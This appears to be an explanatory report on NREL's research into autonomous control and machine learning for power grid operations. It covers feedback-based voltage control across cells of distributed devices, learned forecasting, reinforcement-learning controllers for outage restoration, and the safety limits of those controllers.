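# NREL's research on AI and autonomous control for power grid operations

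## How a power grid is run and what NREL wants to automate

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) is a United States government laboratory in Golden, Colorado, that researches energy technology. It studies how software could help power grid operators or take over some of their tasks. One line of this research uses machine learning, meaning software that learns from data, to forecast supply and demand and to control equipment. Another project, eGridGPT, is an assistant for control room operators that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. NREL's autonomous energy systems (AES) programme aims to coordinate millions of small devices, such as rooftop solar panels, batteries and car chargers, through layers of local controllers.

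NREL opened in 1977 as the Solar Energy Research Institute, according to *National Laboratory of the Rockies*, a history by MRIGlobal, one of the organizations that manage it. The federal government owns the laboratory, and the Department of Energy (DOE) funds and oversees the contractor that runs it (U.S. Department of Energy, *National Laboratory of the Rockies Documents*). On 1 December 2025, DOE renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). DOE's *Energy Department Renames NREL "National Lab of the Rockies"* (2025) linked the new name to a mission broader than the laboratory's historical emphasis on renewable energy. Grid reliability remains one of its research areas. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that DOE's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

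### Why supply must match demand every second

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so at every moment generators have to produce what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. In a conventional power station, a heavy rotor spins in step with the rotors of every other station in the region. Their common speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz, in North America. If customers draw more than the stations supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds the rotors up, and the frequency rises.

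The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's bulk grid, compares balancing the grid to running a water utility. In NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), pumps fill a tank, customers drain it, and the water level, which represents frequency, has to stay within tight limits. Frequency is the same throughout each of North America's four interconnections (Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec), so when a large generator fails in one utility's area, which happens daily, frequency dips for every utility in the interconnection.

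No human operator could respond to such a fall in time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020) states that generators must raise or lower their output automatically within a few seconds to stop a change in frequency. The momentum of the rotors slows the fall at first. Then governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, feed more energy to each machine. A typical governor has a "droop" of 5%, meaning that it would call for the generator's full output if frequency were off by 5%, or 3 hertz, so it calls for about 1% of full output when frequency dips by 0.03 hertz. If frequency keeps falling to a preset value, relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

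Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz. That is the job of automatic generation control, software that adjusts selected generators over the following minutes. Each balancing authority, the organization that matches supply and demand within one area, runs its own. The software works from a number called the area control error (ACE), in megawatts (MW). Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

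ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that expresses the area's share of the duty to support frequency. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is drawing 310 MW, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10 and the frequency term −5, so ACE is −10 − (−5) = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high, because its duty to help lower frequency justifies drawing only 5 MW more than it bought, and it is drawing 10 MW more.

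Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it separately from frequency. Too little makes motors run hot, and too much damages equipment. Operators hold it near its scheduled value largely by managing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth to sustain magnetic and electric fields without doing useful work. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* lists balancing reactive power and keeping the flow on each line below the level that overheats it among the key concepts of reliable operation. A grid running at exactly 60 hertz can therefore still have an overloaded line or a neighbourhood where the voltage is too high or too low.

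These problems differ between the two parts of the grid, transmission and distribution. Transmission lines carry bulk power at high voltage over long distances, usually with several routes between any two points. Distribution lines carry it at lower voltage from local substations to homes and businesses, mostly along branching circuits. The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres for transmission, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to the NREL report *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Distribution systems typically have far fewer instruments, because installing them everywhere can cost too much.

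### One operating cycle

A transmission control room starts with a forecast of how much electricity customers will use, typically made a day or more ahead and revised as the hour approaches. Demand follows similar curves from season to season, and for decades those curves were most of what a forecaster needed. With large amounts of wind and solar power, the forecast has to cover supply as well. In California, other sources have to ramp up quickly each evening as solar output disappears.

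Planners use the forecast to schedule which generators will run, how much power each will produce, and how much the area will buy or sell. They look for the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. They hold some capacity in reserve in case the forecast is wrong or a generator fails.

Once the hour arrives, the control room monitors the grid through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers measurements from field devices and sends commands back to equipment. The measurements show which breakers are open, how much power is flowing and what the voltages are. Most SCADA systems poll their data points one after another, every two to six seconds, so the readings are not all taken at the same instant. NERC considers these readings good enough for balancing.

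The measurements are not good enough to describe the whole network, because some places have no meter, some messages get lost, and some readings are wrong. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that appears to carry 58 MW while the breakers connecting it appear to be open. Both cannot be true, so the network model may be out of date and a breaker actually closed, or the meter may be faulty.

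State estimation sorts this out. It is a calculation in the energy management system (EMS), the control room software that analyses the transmission grid, and it finds the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the measurements together. In the textbook version, the software chooses the state *x* that minimizes

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where *zᵢ* is a measurement, *hᵢ(x)* is what that meter ought to read if the grid were in state *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's usual error. Accurate meters count for more than poor ones. Because a transmission grid has more measurements than the calculation strictly needs, a bad reading tends to stand out against its neighbours.

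Choi and colleagues report that transmission control rooms typically run state estimation within 60 seconds and solve about 99.9% of cases, which they credit to redundant measurements and engineers who quickly correct the model. A case counts as solved when the calculation reaches an answer, whether or not that answer is accurate. Even at that rate, a control room that ran the calculation once a minute would have one or two failures a day. Still, the method has worked for decades without machine learning, so AI has less to fix in transmission than in distribution, where sparse measurements make it hard to run state estimation at all.

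Once the EMS has an estimate of the grid's present state, it can test what would happen if something broke, which is called contingency analysis. The software removes a line or a generator from the model, recalculates the flows, records any overload or unacceptable voltage, and moves on to the next item on its list. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW and each is carrying 70 MW. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, its 70 MW shifts to the other, which then carries 140 MW and may fail too, pushing its load onto lines further away. To prevent this, an operator has to reduce the combined flow to 100 MW before either line fails.

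A person still decides whether to do so. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from one of NERC's regional bodies, describes the regular check on the grid's condition as a human assessment of the results from state estimation and contingency analysis. Choi and colleagues break the operator's reasoning into smaller steps. The operator works out what a reading means and whether it is normal, asks what will happen if it persists, finds the procedure that applies, and simulates possible remedies. Operators then consult one another, agree on a decision, issue instructions and check the result, by which time SCADA has delivered many new sets of readings.

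NERC's rules make this routine legally binding. The 2003 blackout cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The investigators called for mandatory, enforceable standards and better training and certification of operators, as ACHR News reported in *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Today NERC drafts the standards and FERC approves them under the Federal Power Act, as in FERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (2017). Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, a transmission operator must ensure that the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes and must start its plan to relieve the problem when a limit is exceeded. Generator operators and local distribution companies must follow the transmission operator's instructions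 unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC also examines and certifies individual operators. The full set of standards ran to 1,926 pages, according to Choi, Jain and colleagues in *eGridGPT* (2024), NREL's report on its language-model assistant.

### What small devices change

Engineers designed this cycle around large power stations that operators could monitor and control from a control room. A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small device at or near the customer that makes, stores or flexibly uses electricity, such as a rooftop solar panel, home battery or car charger. When the solar panels on a street produce more power than the street uses, the excess flows back towards the substation, opposite to the direction the local grid was built for. Transmission and distribution operators then have to coordinate much more closely,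 because each can now cause problems for the other.

The control room also cannot see many of these devices, because they sit behind the customer's meter. A house that uses 5 kilowatts while its panels make 4 looks to the operator like a house that uses 1. If a cloud passes and the panels drop to nothing, demand seems to jump fivefold though nobody has switched anything on. Forecasting demand across a city therefore means forecasting cloud cover too. Existing tools do not help much. Earlier versions of SCADA and EMS software did not model batteries within their generator elements, and Choi and colleagues note that upgrading a control room to a version that does can take years.

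*Autonomous Energy Systems*, a presentation by the director of NREL's power systems centre (Kroposki, 2020), compared the roughly 10,000 bulk generators on the US grid with a future of some 100 million DERs. It estimated 10 to 20 million controllable devices for the San Francisco Bay Area alone, assuming a future in which each of 4.3 million customers has solar panels, storage, a smart home and an electric car. Control becomes difficult well before adoption reaches that level. Kroposki wrote on one slide that nobody knows how to do this. A control room can telephone power stations or send each one its own output target, but it cannot do the same for a million water heaters that must also meet their owners' need for hot water.

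### Four degrees of automation

Proposals to automate grid operation differ most in how much the software does before a person steps in. Four levels of automation are enough to compare NREL's work with the software that control rooms already have.

| Degree | What happens | Familiar example | NREL's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Software supplies a measurement, estimate or forecast, and a person decides what to do about it | State estimation, contingency analysis | Forecasts of demand, wind and solar power |
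| Recommends | Software proposes a particular action, and a person takes it or leaves it | A calculation that suggests new generator settings | eGridGPT |
| Acts after approval | Software carries out an action once a person has agreed to it | A breaker command that an operator confirms on screen | None of the main projects |
| Acts alone | Software or equipment changes the grid without asking | Governors, automatic generation control | AES |

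The boundaries are not exact. A forecast is only information as long as a person reviews it. If scheduling software reads it directly and nobody checks the schedule, the forecast in effect determines which power stations run. eGridGPT is easier to place. In its published design, the operator makes the final decision because, according to Choi and colleagues, the assistant is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. Letting it carry out actions after the operator approves them would move it down a row in the table and raise security questions that an advice-only tool can partly avoid.

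AES belongs in the last row because of its speed. NLR's *Autonomous Energy Systems* describes algorithms that balance supply and demand every second and spare central operators an overwhelming amount of data. Nobody can approve new instructions for thousands of batteries every second. The laboratory has tested the approach in its own facilities and in small real-world demonstrations, on a far smaller scale than the hundreds of millions of devices it envisions.

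Equipment on a power grid can act alone without AI. A governor has always done so, following a rule that an engineer can write on one line and test on one machine. A learned controller, whose rule comes from data or simulation, is much harder to check this way, whichever row it is in. The row determines who can catch a mistake. An operator can reject a poor recommendation, but if AES sends a bad setting to a neighbourhood's batteries, the protection has to come from limits that engineers built into the controllers and devices beforehand.

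## Autonomous energy systems: coordinating many small devices

In *Autonomous Energy Grids*, Kroposki, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2017) set out the idea that became the AES programme. Because no control centre could manage hundreds of millions of DERs one by one, they proposed dividing the grid into cells that would each control their own devices and exchange only a little information with the others.

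NREL had already developed much of the control method in a project for ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research. That project produced the first hardware version and ran a single cell in the laboratory, according to The Bridge's *The Future of Renewable Energy Transmission* (2020). In Microgrid Knowledge's *The Quick-Thinking, Self-Driving Energy Grid of the Future*, Kroposki described a laboratory circuit with 100 controllable devices and one level of control. NLR lists a first workshop, on "autonomous energy grids", in 2017 and a second, on "autonomous energy systems", in 2019. The programme now covers buildings and vehicles too.

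A cell can be as small as one house. Kroposki told Utility Dive that the next level up might be a distribution circuit, and the one above that a substation. Some cells have enough generation to disconnect and run alone as a microgrid. The others count as cells only because one controller manages the devices inside them.

While a cell is connected, it takes its frequency from the larger grid and coordinates with its neighbours how much power crosses each boundary. When disconnected, it has to maintain frequency and voltage itself. Kroposki and colleagues proposed doing this on several timescales. Every 5 to 15 minutes, a computer in the cell would set the droop settings, which work like those on power station governors. Every second or few tens of seconds, an optimization would update each device's power target, and every 50 to 100 milliseconds droop control would adjust the targets. The inverters,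 the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, would follow the adjusted targets continuously and stay synchronized with one another.

### The feedback loop

The once-a-second optimization is central to AES. Grid operators' standard calculation for finding the cheapest settings that keep a grid within its limits is called optimal power flow. It needs an accurate model of the network and a reading of every customer's power use, and those readings may be out of date by the time it finishes. Feedback-based optimization instead makes one small correction, measures how the grid responds, and then makes another.

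Suppose a solar inverter has 12 kilowatts (kW) available. The penalty for cutting its output is ½(p − 12)², where p is the output in kW, so each further kilowatt cut adds more to the penalty than the last. Each kilowatt of output raises the local voltage by 0.5% of its nominal value, so at full output the voltage is 6% above nominal, which exceeds the limit of 5%.

The controller keeps a number called a multiplier, which sets the penalty for raising the voltage and starts at zero. At each step, the controller measures the voltage and adds twice the excess, in percentage points, to the multiplier. The inverter then chooses the output that minimizes its own cost plus the penalty for its effect on voltage. That output is 12 minus 0.5 times the multiplier.

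| Output (kW) | Voltage above nominal | Excess (percentage points) | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10.5 | 5.25% | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 10.25 | 5.125% | 0.125 | 3.75 |
| 10 (settled) | 5% | 0 | 4 |

The controller did not need to know how much power the neighbours were using. If one of them switches on an oven, the voltage drops, the multiplier falls and the inverter's output rises again. However, the voltage stayed above the limit throughout the initial correction, so the method brings voltage back to a limit but does not guarantee that it will never cross it.

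This example follows the form in *Photovoltaic Inverter Controllers Seeking AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions* (2015), in which a device finds its best output for the current multiplier. Dall'Anese and Simonetto (2016), in *Optimal Power Flow Pursuit*, had each device take only a small step towards it. For real power, with many devices *i* and many measured locations *n*, their updates are:

λₙ(new) = max{0, λₙ + α(vₙ − vmax − ελₙ)}

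μₙ(new) = max{0, μₙ + α(vmin − vₙ − εμₙ)}

pᵢ(new) = the feasible output nearest to pᵢ − α[fᵢ′(pᵢ) + Σₙ Rₙᵢ(λₙ − μₙ) + νpᵢ]

Here λ is the multiplier for voltage that is too high and μ is the multiplier for voltage that is too low. The measured voltage at location *n* is vₙ, the slope of device *i*'s cost function is fᵢ′, and Rₙᵢ is the device's effect on that voltage. The step size α sets how strongly the controller reacts. The small constants ε and ν make the convergence proof work but introduce a slight error in the answer. With an ε of 0.01, the inverter above would settle at about 10.08 kW and leave the voltage just over its limit.

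In *Real-Time Feedback-Based Optimization of Distribution Grids*, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2017) added multipliers for overloaded lines and for the power drawn at the substation, so that a whole neighbourhood could follow a request from the grid operator. Their version also starts each step from the device's measured output, in case the device did not follow the last command. For equipment that can only be on or off, the controller carries forward the difference between the ideal setting and the actual one, so that the two match on average.

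Engineers write down the costs, limits and update rule, and nothing in the rule comes from training data, so none of this is machine learning. NREL uses machine learning for supporting tasks, such as estimating voltages where meters are sparse. NREL's *Control Algorithms for Autonomous Energy Systems* lists reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, as a separate line of work.

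### What the mathematics guarantees

Because the rule is explicit, its designers can prove things about it. Dall'Anese and Simonetto proved that the settings and multipliers approach the moving optimum and then stay within a distance of

(√2·α·e + σ) / (1 − ρ)

where *e* is the largest error from measurement and modelling, σ is the furthest the optimum moves between steps, and ρ is the share of the remaining distance that survives each step. The proof requires smooth, convex costs, meaning that each further cut costs a device at least as much as the last. It also requires that some combination of settings satisfies every limit at every moment, that errors stay bounded, and that α is small enough to keep ρ below 1.

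Too large a step size would make the inverter's output oscillate. If the controller added ten times the excess to the multiplier, instead of twice the excess, output would fall from 12 kW to 7 kW and the voltage would drop well below the limit. The multiplier would then return to zero, output would jump back to 12 kW, and the cycle would repeat.

The theorem does not cover the controller that Dall'Anese and Simonetto simulated. With their costs and constants, the formula requires the step size α to be below about 0.000006, but they used 0.2, which they had chosen by experiment. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the larger step may well be stable, and it worked in their test. Still, a utility would have to establish by testing that its own settings are safe.

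That test used a model of a 37-node circuit with 18 solar systems, and load and sunlight data recorded every second in Anatolia, California. It compared the coordinated controllers with a common method in which each inverter reacts only to its own voltage by absorbing reactive power. The common method failed to keep voltage under the limit between 11:30 and 13:00, when the inverters were delivering so much solar power that they had too little capacity left for reactive power. The coordinated controllers, which could also cut real power, brought voltage back under the limit within one or two seconds when it went over.

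Bernstein and Dall'Anese simulated a real Southern California Edison circuit serving 362 customers, with a communication delay of a tenth of a second per link. Under a clear sky, power at the substation closely followed the requested level. Without control, passing clouds caused swings of up to 1.8 MW. The batteries reduced these swings, but eliminated them only when the researchers tripled battery capacity. Voltage was easy to regulate on this circuit, so they also tripled the solar capacity and lowered the upper voltage limit to 1% above nominal. The controller still regulated voltage while following the substation target.

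### Dividing the work among cells

A single coordinator can run this loop for one circuit but not for a city. Each device needs a signal that adds up the multipliers from every location, each weighted by the device's effect on the voltage there. A thousand devices and a thousand locations require a million weights, and that number grows with the square of the network's size.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Distributed Voltage Regulation in Networked Autonomous Grids*, found a shortcut in the branching shape of distribution circuits. In the usual simplified model, how much real power at one house affects the voltage at another depends on the resistance of the wires that both share on the way back to the substation. Any house on one branch shares the same stretch of wire with every house on another branch. A coordinator therefore does not need to treat those houses separately.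 Leaving aside locations outside any cell, the signal for device *i* in cell *k* is:

signalᵢ = Σ(j in cell k) Rᵢⱼmⱼ + Σ(other cells h) RₕₖMₕ

Here mⱼ is the high-voltage multiplier minus the low-voltage one at location *j*, and Mₕ is the total of these differences in cell *h*.

Each device chooses its output using its own cost, physical limits and local voltage. A regional coordinator uses data on the wires inside its cell to compute the first sum. It sends one total to a central coordinator, which has data only on the wires that link the cells and returns the second sum. The central coordinator receives no details from inside a cell, and no device has to reveal its owner's costs. In exact arithmetic, this method gives the same answer as a single central controller, so dividing the work saves time without losing accuracy.

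Zhou and colleagues tested this on a simulated circuit of 11,000 nodes, simplified to 4,521, with just over 1,000 controllable points divided among four cells. The computation took about 25 seconds on a laptop, while the central version took almost four times as long. The researchers put the speedup at more than tenfold after accounting for the four cells working in parallel. All voltages ended within 5% of nominal, which the circuit's conventional equipment had not achieved. The loads were held constant during the computation, so the test measured speed and accuracy but did not show whether the method can keep up with a changing grid.

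Three years later, NREL announced in *Large-Scale Experiments Demonstrate Advanced Controls for Autonomous Energy Systems* (2021) that it had optimized more than 1 million DERs in a large test, nearly all of them simulated. The researchers built a realistic model of the San Francisco Bay Area's grid, with seven large sections of a couple of hundred circuits each and nearly 1 million nodes, many of which represented several devices. They connected 90 physical devices to the model, including battery, solar and car-charging inverters. In this kind of test, called hardware-in-the-loop, real equipment responds to simulated grid conditions and its response feeds back into the simulation.

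At first the computation was too large for any utility's software. The team wrote a program to configure the thousand or so circuits automatically and also divided state estimation among the cells. These and other changes cut computing time more than tenfold. The researchers also ran scenarios with 100% renewable power and combined second-by-second voltage control with hourly scheduling on the transmission grid.

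NREL's announcement has no figures for voltage, cost or the length of the run. The test is good evidence that the calculation can scale to a metropolitan area and that real inverters can take part in it. It is weaker evidence about how a million real devices would behave, because the simulated ones did only what the researchers had programmed them to do.

### Use outside the laboratory

The best-known field test took place at Basalt Vista, a development of 27 homes for teachers and local workers in Colorado. The local utility is Holy Cross Energy, a cooperative with about 60,000 customers. Four of the homes had solar panels, a battery, a car charger and controllable heating and hot water. For three days an AES algorithm controlled these devices, with the aim of keeping the net power through the homes' two transformers as close to zero as possible and the voltage within its limits. NLR's 2024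 fact sheet lists the work among its successes but does not report how close to zero the net power came. Bryan Hannegan, the cooperative's chief executive, had earlier told Utility Dive that no results were public yet and that the project gave his staff confidence that they could manage DERs usefully.

The laboratory also put its algorithms on controllers made by Heila Technologies at a 6.5-hectare farm with a 785 kW microgrid, where 20 pieces of equipment, including solar panels, fuel cells, a microturbine and batteries, worked together as one power plant. As of May 2026, NLR was still planning to extend control at Holy Cross from a few homes to the whole system.

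Utilities already buy DER management systems, software that monitors such devices and sends them instructions. According to the 2024 fact sheet, no commercial product could manage millions of devices in real time. NREL's algorithms have had limited commercial use. NREL's *Autonomous Energy Systems Expand Into Real-World Applications* (2022) reports that one partner in the Bay Area project installed them on its microgrid software, and that an energy software company licensed another NREL product, OptGrid, for industrial sites. NREL and Southern Company have been evaluating a substation controller that would manage batteries either directly or through the companies that aggregate them.

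Larger trials were still under way when NREL's *Automation Is Key to Managing a More Complex Power Grid* appeared. Portland General Electric plans to fit more than 575 buildings with controllable devices and hopes to gain 1.4 MW of flexible demand. That project is due to finish in 2027. Another project, REORG, splits a damaged grid into microgrids and reconnects them as power returns. It worked in the laboratory on a replica of a cooperative's network, but a live demonstration was still to come. The wider research field has also moved towards practice. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (2023) covers a controller of the same family in a distribution grid, and *Stability and Performance of Online Feedback Optimization for Distribution Grid Flexibility* (2025) examines the method's stability.

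The financial case is plausible but thin. NLR's fact sheet compares $588,500 for 1,177 device controllers with $710,700 for conventional voltage equipment that performs about as well. The controllers cost $500 each, including $100 to sign up the customer and $200 for maintenance. An extra $104 per device would eliminate the saving, and the $100 sign-up estimate may be too low.

### What could go wrong on a live grid

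Delays can make a stable control loop unstable. If the inverter's voltage readings arrive one step late, its output overshoots to 9.5 kW and then settles at 10. If they arrive three steps late, the output keeps swinging between roughly 7.5 and 12 kW. Making the inverter react more slowly would stop the swings but leave voltage too high for longer. NREL lists tolerance of delayed and unsynchronized data among its design goals. Bernstein and Dall'Anese assumed in their proof that all updates are synchronized, although they expected a similar proof to work without that assumption.

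When a message is lost, a device keeps acting on an old multiplier. Bernstein and Dall'Anese point out that this is better than no control, because the device can still choose a sensible output if the central computer fails. But the old multiplier may be wrong once conditions change, such as when a cloud passes. Kroposki and colleagues proposed that a cell switch to independent control during long outages.

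The method copes best with errors in the network model. Suppose the model assumes that each kilowatt raises the inverter's voltage by 0.5%, but the true figure is 0.6%. A single calculation using the model would set output at 10 kW, leaving the voltage 6% above nominal, when the limit is 5%. The feedback loop would keep reducing output until the measured voltage met the limit, at about 8.3 kW. The controller still relies on the model to decide which devices should respond and by how much, so a moderate error would assign too much of the adjustment to the wrong devices, and a very large one could stop the loop from settling.

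Feedback offers no such protection against false measurements. If an attacker made the inverter's meter read one percentage point low, the controller would see no excess at 12 kW and would leave the real voltage at 6% above nominal. The stability theorem covers errors of a known maximum size, so it may not hold when an attacker chooses the size. Kroposki and colleagues wrote in 2017 that security must be built into the devices. In 2022 NREL announced a project on controls that withstand attacks and on "zero-trust" design, in which no device or message is trusted just because it comes from inside the network. NREL also has estimation methods for when an attack cuts off some measurements. These responses are reasonable, but neither the Bay Area announcement nor the account of the Basalt Vista test reports a trial with hostile devices.

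Owners can also leave. The controller then treats their equipment as part of the uncontrolled load, and the remaining devices make up the difference without anyone metering those that left. This works only while enough devices remain. If a neighbour's uncontrolled panels alone pushed the voltage 6% above nominal, the inverter in the example could shut down and the voltage would still be too high. NREL proposes paying owners to take part. Xinyang Zhou, one of the leaders of the Bay Area project, imagined a signal offering an owner one cent to lower output slightly, but said that such local markets did not exist on real systems.

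### The self-driving grid

Early on, the programme's researchers promised much more than automatic voltage control. Kroposki and colleagues compared their grid to a driverless car and wrote that it would "not require physical operators". Microgrid Knowledge reported Kroposki's view that the grid would operate without human intervention. According to NREL, team members asked in a 2020 magazine article whether a national grid could run in a decentralized, automated way and answered "definitely yes".

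In simulations, in the laboratory and at a few small sites, NREL has shown that its software can set the output of many devices every second or so without a person approving each change. It has not shown that a utility can run its network without operators, who also deal with fallen lines, repair crews and faults not included in the model. Tom Bialek, the chief engineer of San Diego Gas & Electric and chair of an NREL review panel, told Utility Dive that utilities lacked the computing power and technical standards for such a grid and that it was "easily 10 years away". Hannegan expected the control room to remain and to work more like air traffic control. By 2024 NREL was offering AES as a set of controls to add to existing control rooms.

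## Machine learning for forecasting and control, and its safety limits

The AES controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. NREL has also used machine learning to forecast demand and to train controllers that develop their own rules.

### Forecasting

A load forecast typically predicts demand for each coming hour from recent electricity use, the calendar and the weather. A solar forecast uses recent output, the sun's position and predicted cloud cover. A single value per hour is not enough for an operator to decide how much capacity to hold in reserve. If the most likely demand is 1,000 MW, for example, the operator needs 50 MW of reserve if demand could reach 1,050 MW, but 200 MW if it could reach 1,200 MW.

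In *BuildingsBench*, Emami, Sahu and Graf (2023) tested whether one model could forecast demand for buildings it had never seen. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 900,000 simulated US buildings. The model received a week of hourly readings, the date and time, the location and the building type, and predicted a range of likely use for each of the next 24 hours. On real commercial buildings, its median error was 13.3% of average load, compared with 16.7% for a simple rule that averaged the same hour over the past seven days. On real homes, the model did slightly worse than the rule, with an error of 79.3% against 77.9%. Electricity use is less regular in homes than in offices, and the model had no weather data.

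Forecast errors for single buildings partly cancel out across a city, but errors caused by a storm do not, because a storm affects every building at once. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that most machine-learning models underperform in extreme weather. They propose using generative AI to create more training examples of rare events.

### Learning to restore power after an outage

Reinforcement learning (RL) goes beyond forecasting by training software to choose actions. The software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022) applies RL to a local grid that a disaster has cut off from the main network for six hours. The grid has a microturbine with limited fuel, a battery, solar panels and a wind turbine.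 Every five minutes, the controller decides how much power to give each of 15 critical loads and how to run each source.

At each step the controller receives a description of the grid, called the state. It consists of wind and solar forecasts, the share of each load served in the previous step, the battery's charge, the remaining fuel, the time of day and the time since the outage began. The controller's action sets the power for each load and the output of the sources, with one source left to make up any difference. The reward for each step is:

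reward = Σ ζᵢpᵢ − 100 Σ ζᵢcᵢ − 10⁸ Σ dₙ²

Here ζᵢ is the priority of load *i*, from 0.2 to 1, pᵢ is the power it receives in kilowatts, and cᵢ is the power cut from it since the last step. The variable dₙ is how far the voltage at location *n* is outside its limits, as a fraction of nominal voltage. Serving 10 kW to a top-priority load adds 10 points per step, but cutting it off subtracts 1,000, more than the load could add in all 72 steps. This penalty teaches the controller to restore only the loads it can keep supplying.

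Training on the full problem from the start gave poor results, so the researchers split it into two stages. In the first, the controller had perfect forecasts and set only the power sources, while a fixed rule distributed the power by priority. The researchers then trained a second neural network, which could also control the loads, to imitate the first. In the second stage, this network was trained on the full problem with imperfect forecasts. With perfect forecasts, the two-stage method reached a training reward of about 23, compared with 18 for the best of three standard algorithms trained without the two stages. The second stage took about 17 hours on one node of NREL's supercomputer, but a trained controller can respond quickly because it does not solve an optimization problem at every step.

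The main test used a simulated circuit with 13 connection points, or buses. The baseline was model predictive control (MPC), which plans the rest of the outage, carries out the first step and then plans again with an updated forecast. With perfect forecasts, the learned controllers scored 91% to 97% as high as MPC. MPC also did better when the forecast error was 5%, but the learned controllers did better with larger errors, because MPC sometimes restored loads that it later had to cut off when wind or solar output fell short.

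In the runs where voltage went outside its limits, it was outside them for less than a tenth as long under the learned controllers as under MPC. However, this comparison favours RL because MPC planned with simplified equations, while the learned controllers had trained on the same detailed simulator that scored both methods. The study also assumed constant demand and left out rapid frequency changes, which can be severe on a small isolated grid. When the researchers repeated the training on a 123-bus circuit with 30 loads, it took only slightly longer.

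NREL has also built tools for training several controllers together. Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released *PowerGridworld*, open-source software that simulates separate controllers on a shared network and can include the resulting power flows in their rewards. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) used one of PowerGridworld's example tasks, in which several buildings must keep a shared voltage within limits. If they fail, every controller is penalised, so a building that acted correctly can lose reward because of its neighbour's mistake.

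### Rewards and hard limits

All of these controllers operated in simulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their controller could break voltage limits and depended on the simulator's accuracy. Government security agencies and researchers outside NREL have also raised concerns about constrained training, proof of stability and falsified data.

The voltage penalty in the load-restoration study discourages violations but does not rule them out. Under the formula above, a voltage 0.1% of nominal outside the limit reduces the score by 100 points. A voltage 0.01% outside reduces it by 1 point, which the controller can recover by serving one more kilowatt to a top-priority load. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the lower voltage limit from 95% to 95.5% of nominal during training, which would leave a margin for small violations. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee that voltages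 will stay within limits under conditions not covered in training.

Ordinary code enforced other limits more strictly. Before an action reached the simulated grid, the code adjusted it to match each generator's capacity, the remaining fuel and the balance between supply and demand, and the neural network could not override it. A similar check could calculate how each proposed action would affect voltage and block any that would break a limit, but it would be only as accurate as its model of the grid.

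Another remedy is to build the limits into training. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL2Grid*, a project outside NREL that involved grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. The main task was to relieve overloaded transmission lines by switching lines on or off and rearranging connections inside substations. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, switching costs almost nothing, while paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But a single substation can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements, too many for conventional optimization to handle well. RL is promising here because software can check a proposed arrangement much faster than it can search through all of them.

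The benchmark measures what share of a month a simulated grid keeps running. These are the results for PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on the easiest version of each task:

| Simulated grid | RL alone | RL acts only when a line exceeds 95% of capacity | Same rule, and software restores the original layout afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
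| 118 substations, with maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

Simple rules based on operators' practice helped greatly, but the best result on the larger grids was only about nine days. Real transmission networks can have thousands of buses. The training runs had a 48-hour limit, so longer training might improve these figures.

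For constrained training, Marchesini and colleagues gave each limit a multiplier, much like the one in the inverter example. The algorithm tries to maximize:

expected reward − Σ λᵢ(Vᵢ − τᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the expected total of violations of limit *i* over a run, τᵢ is the total allowed, and λᵢ is the multiplier. This multiplier responds to violations across training runs, whereas the inverter's responds to live measurements. Even on the 14-substation grid, the constrained controller performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without constraints. The researchers suspect that the penalties made the task too hard to learn. They tested only one constrained algorithm, so others may do better. For now, a utility would still need a separate check on every action.

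### Conditions missing from training

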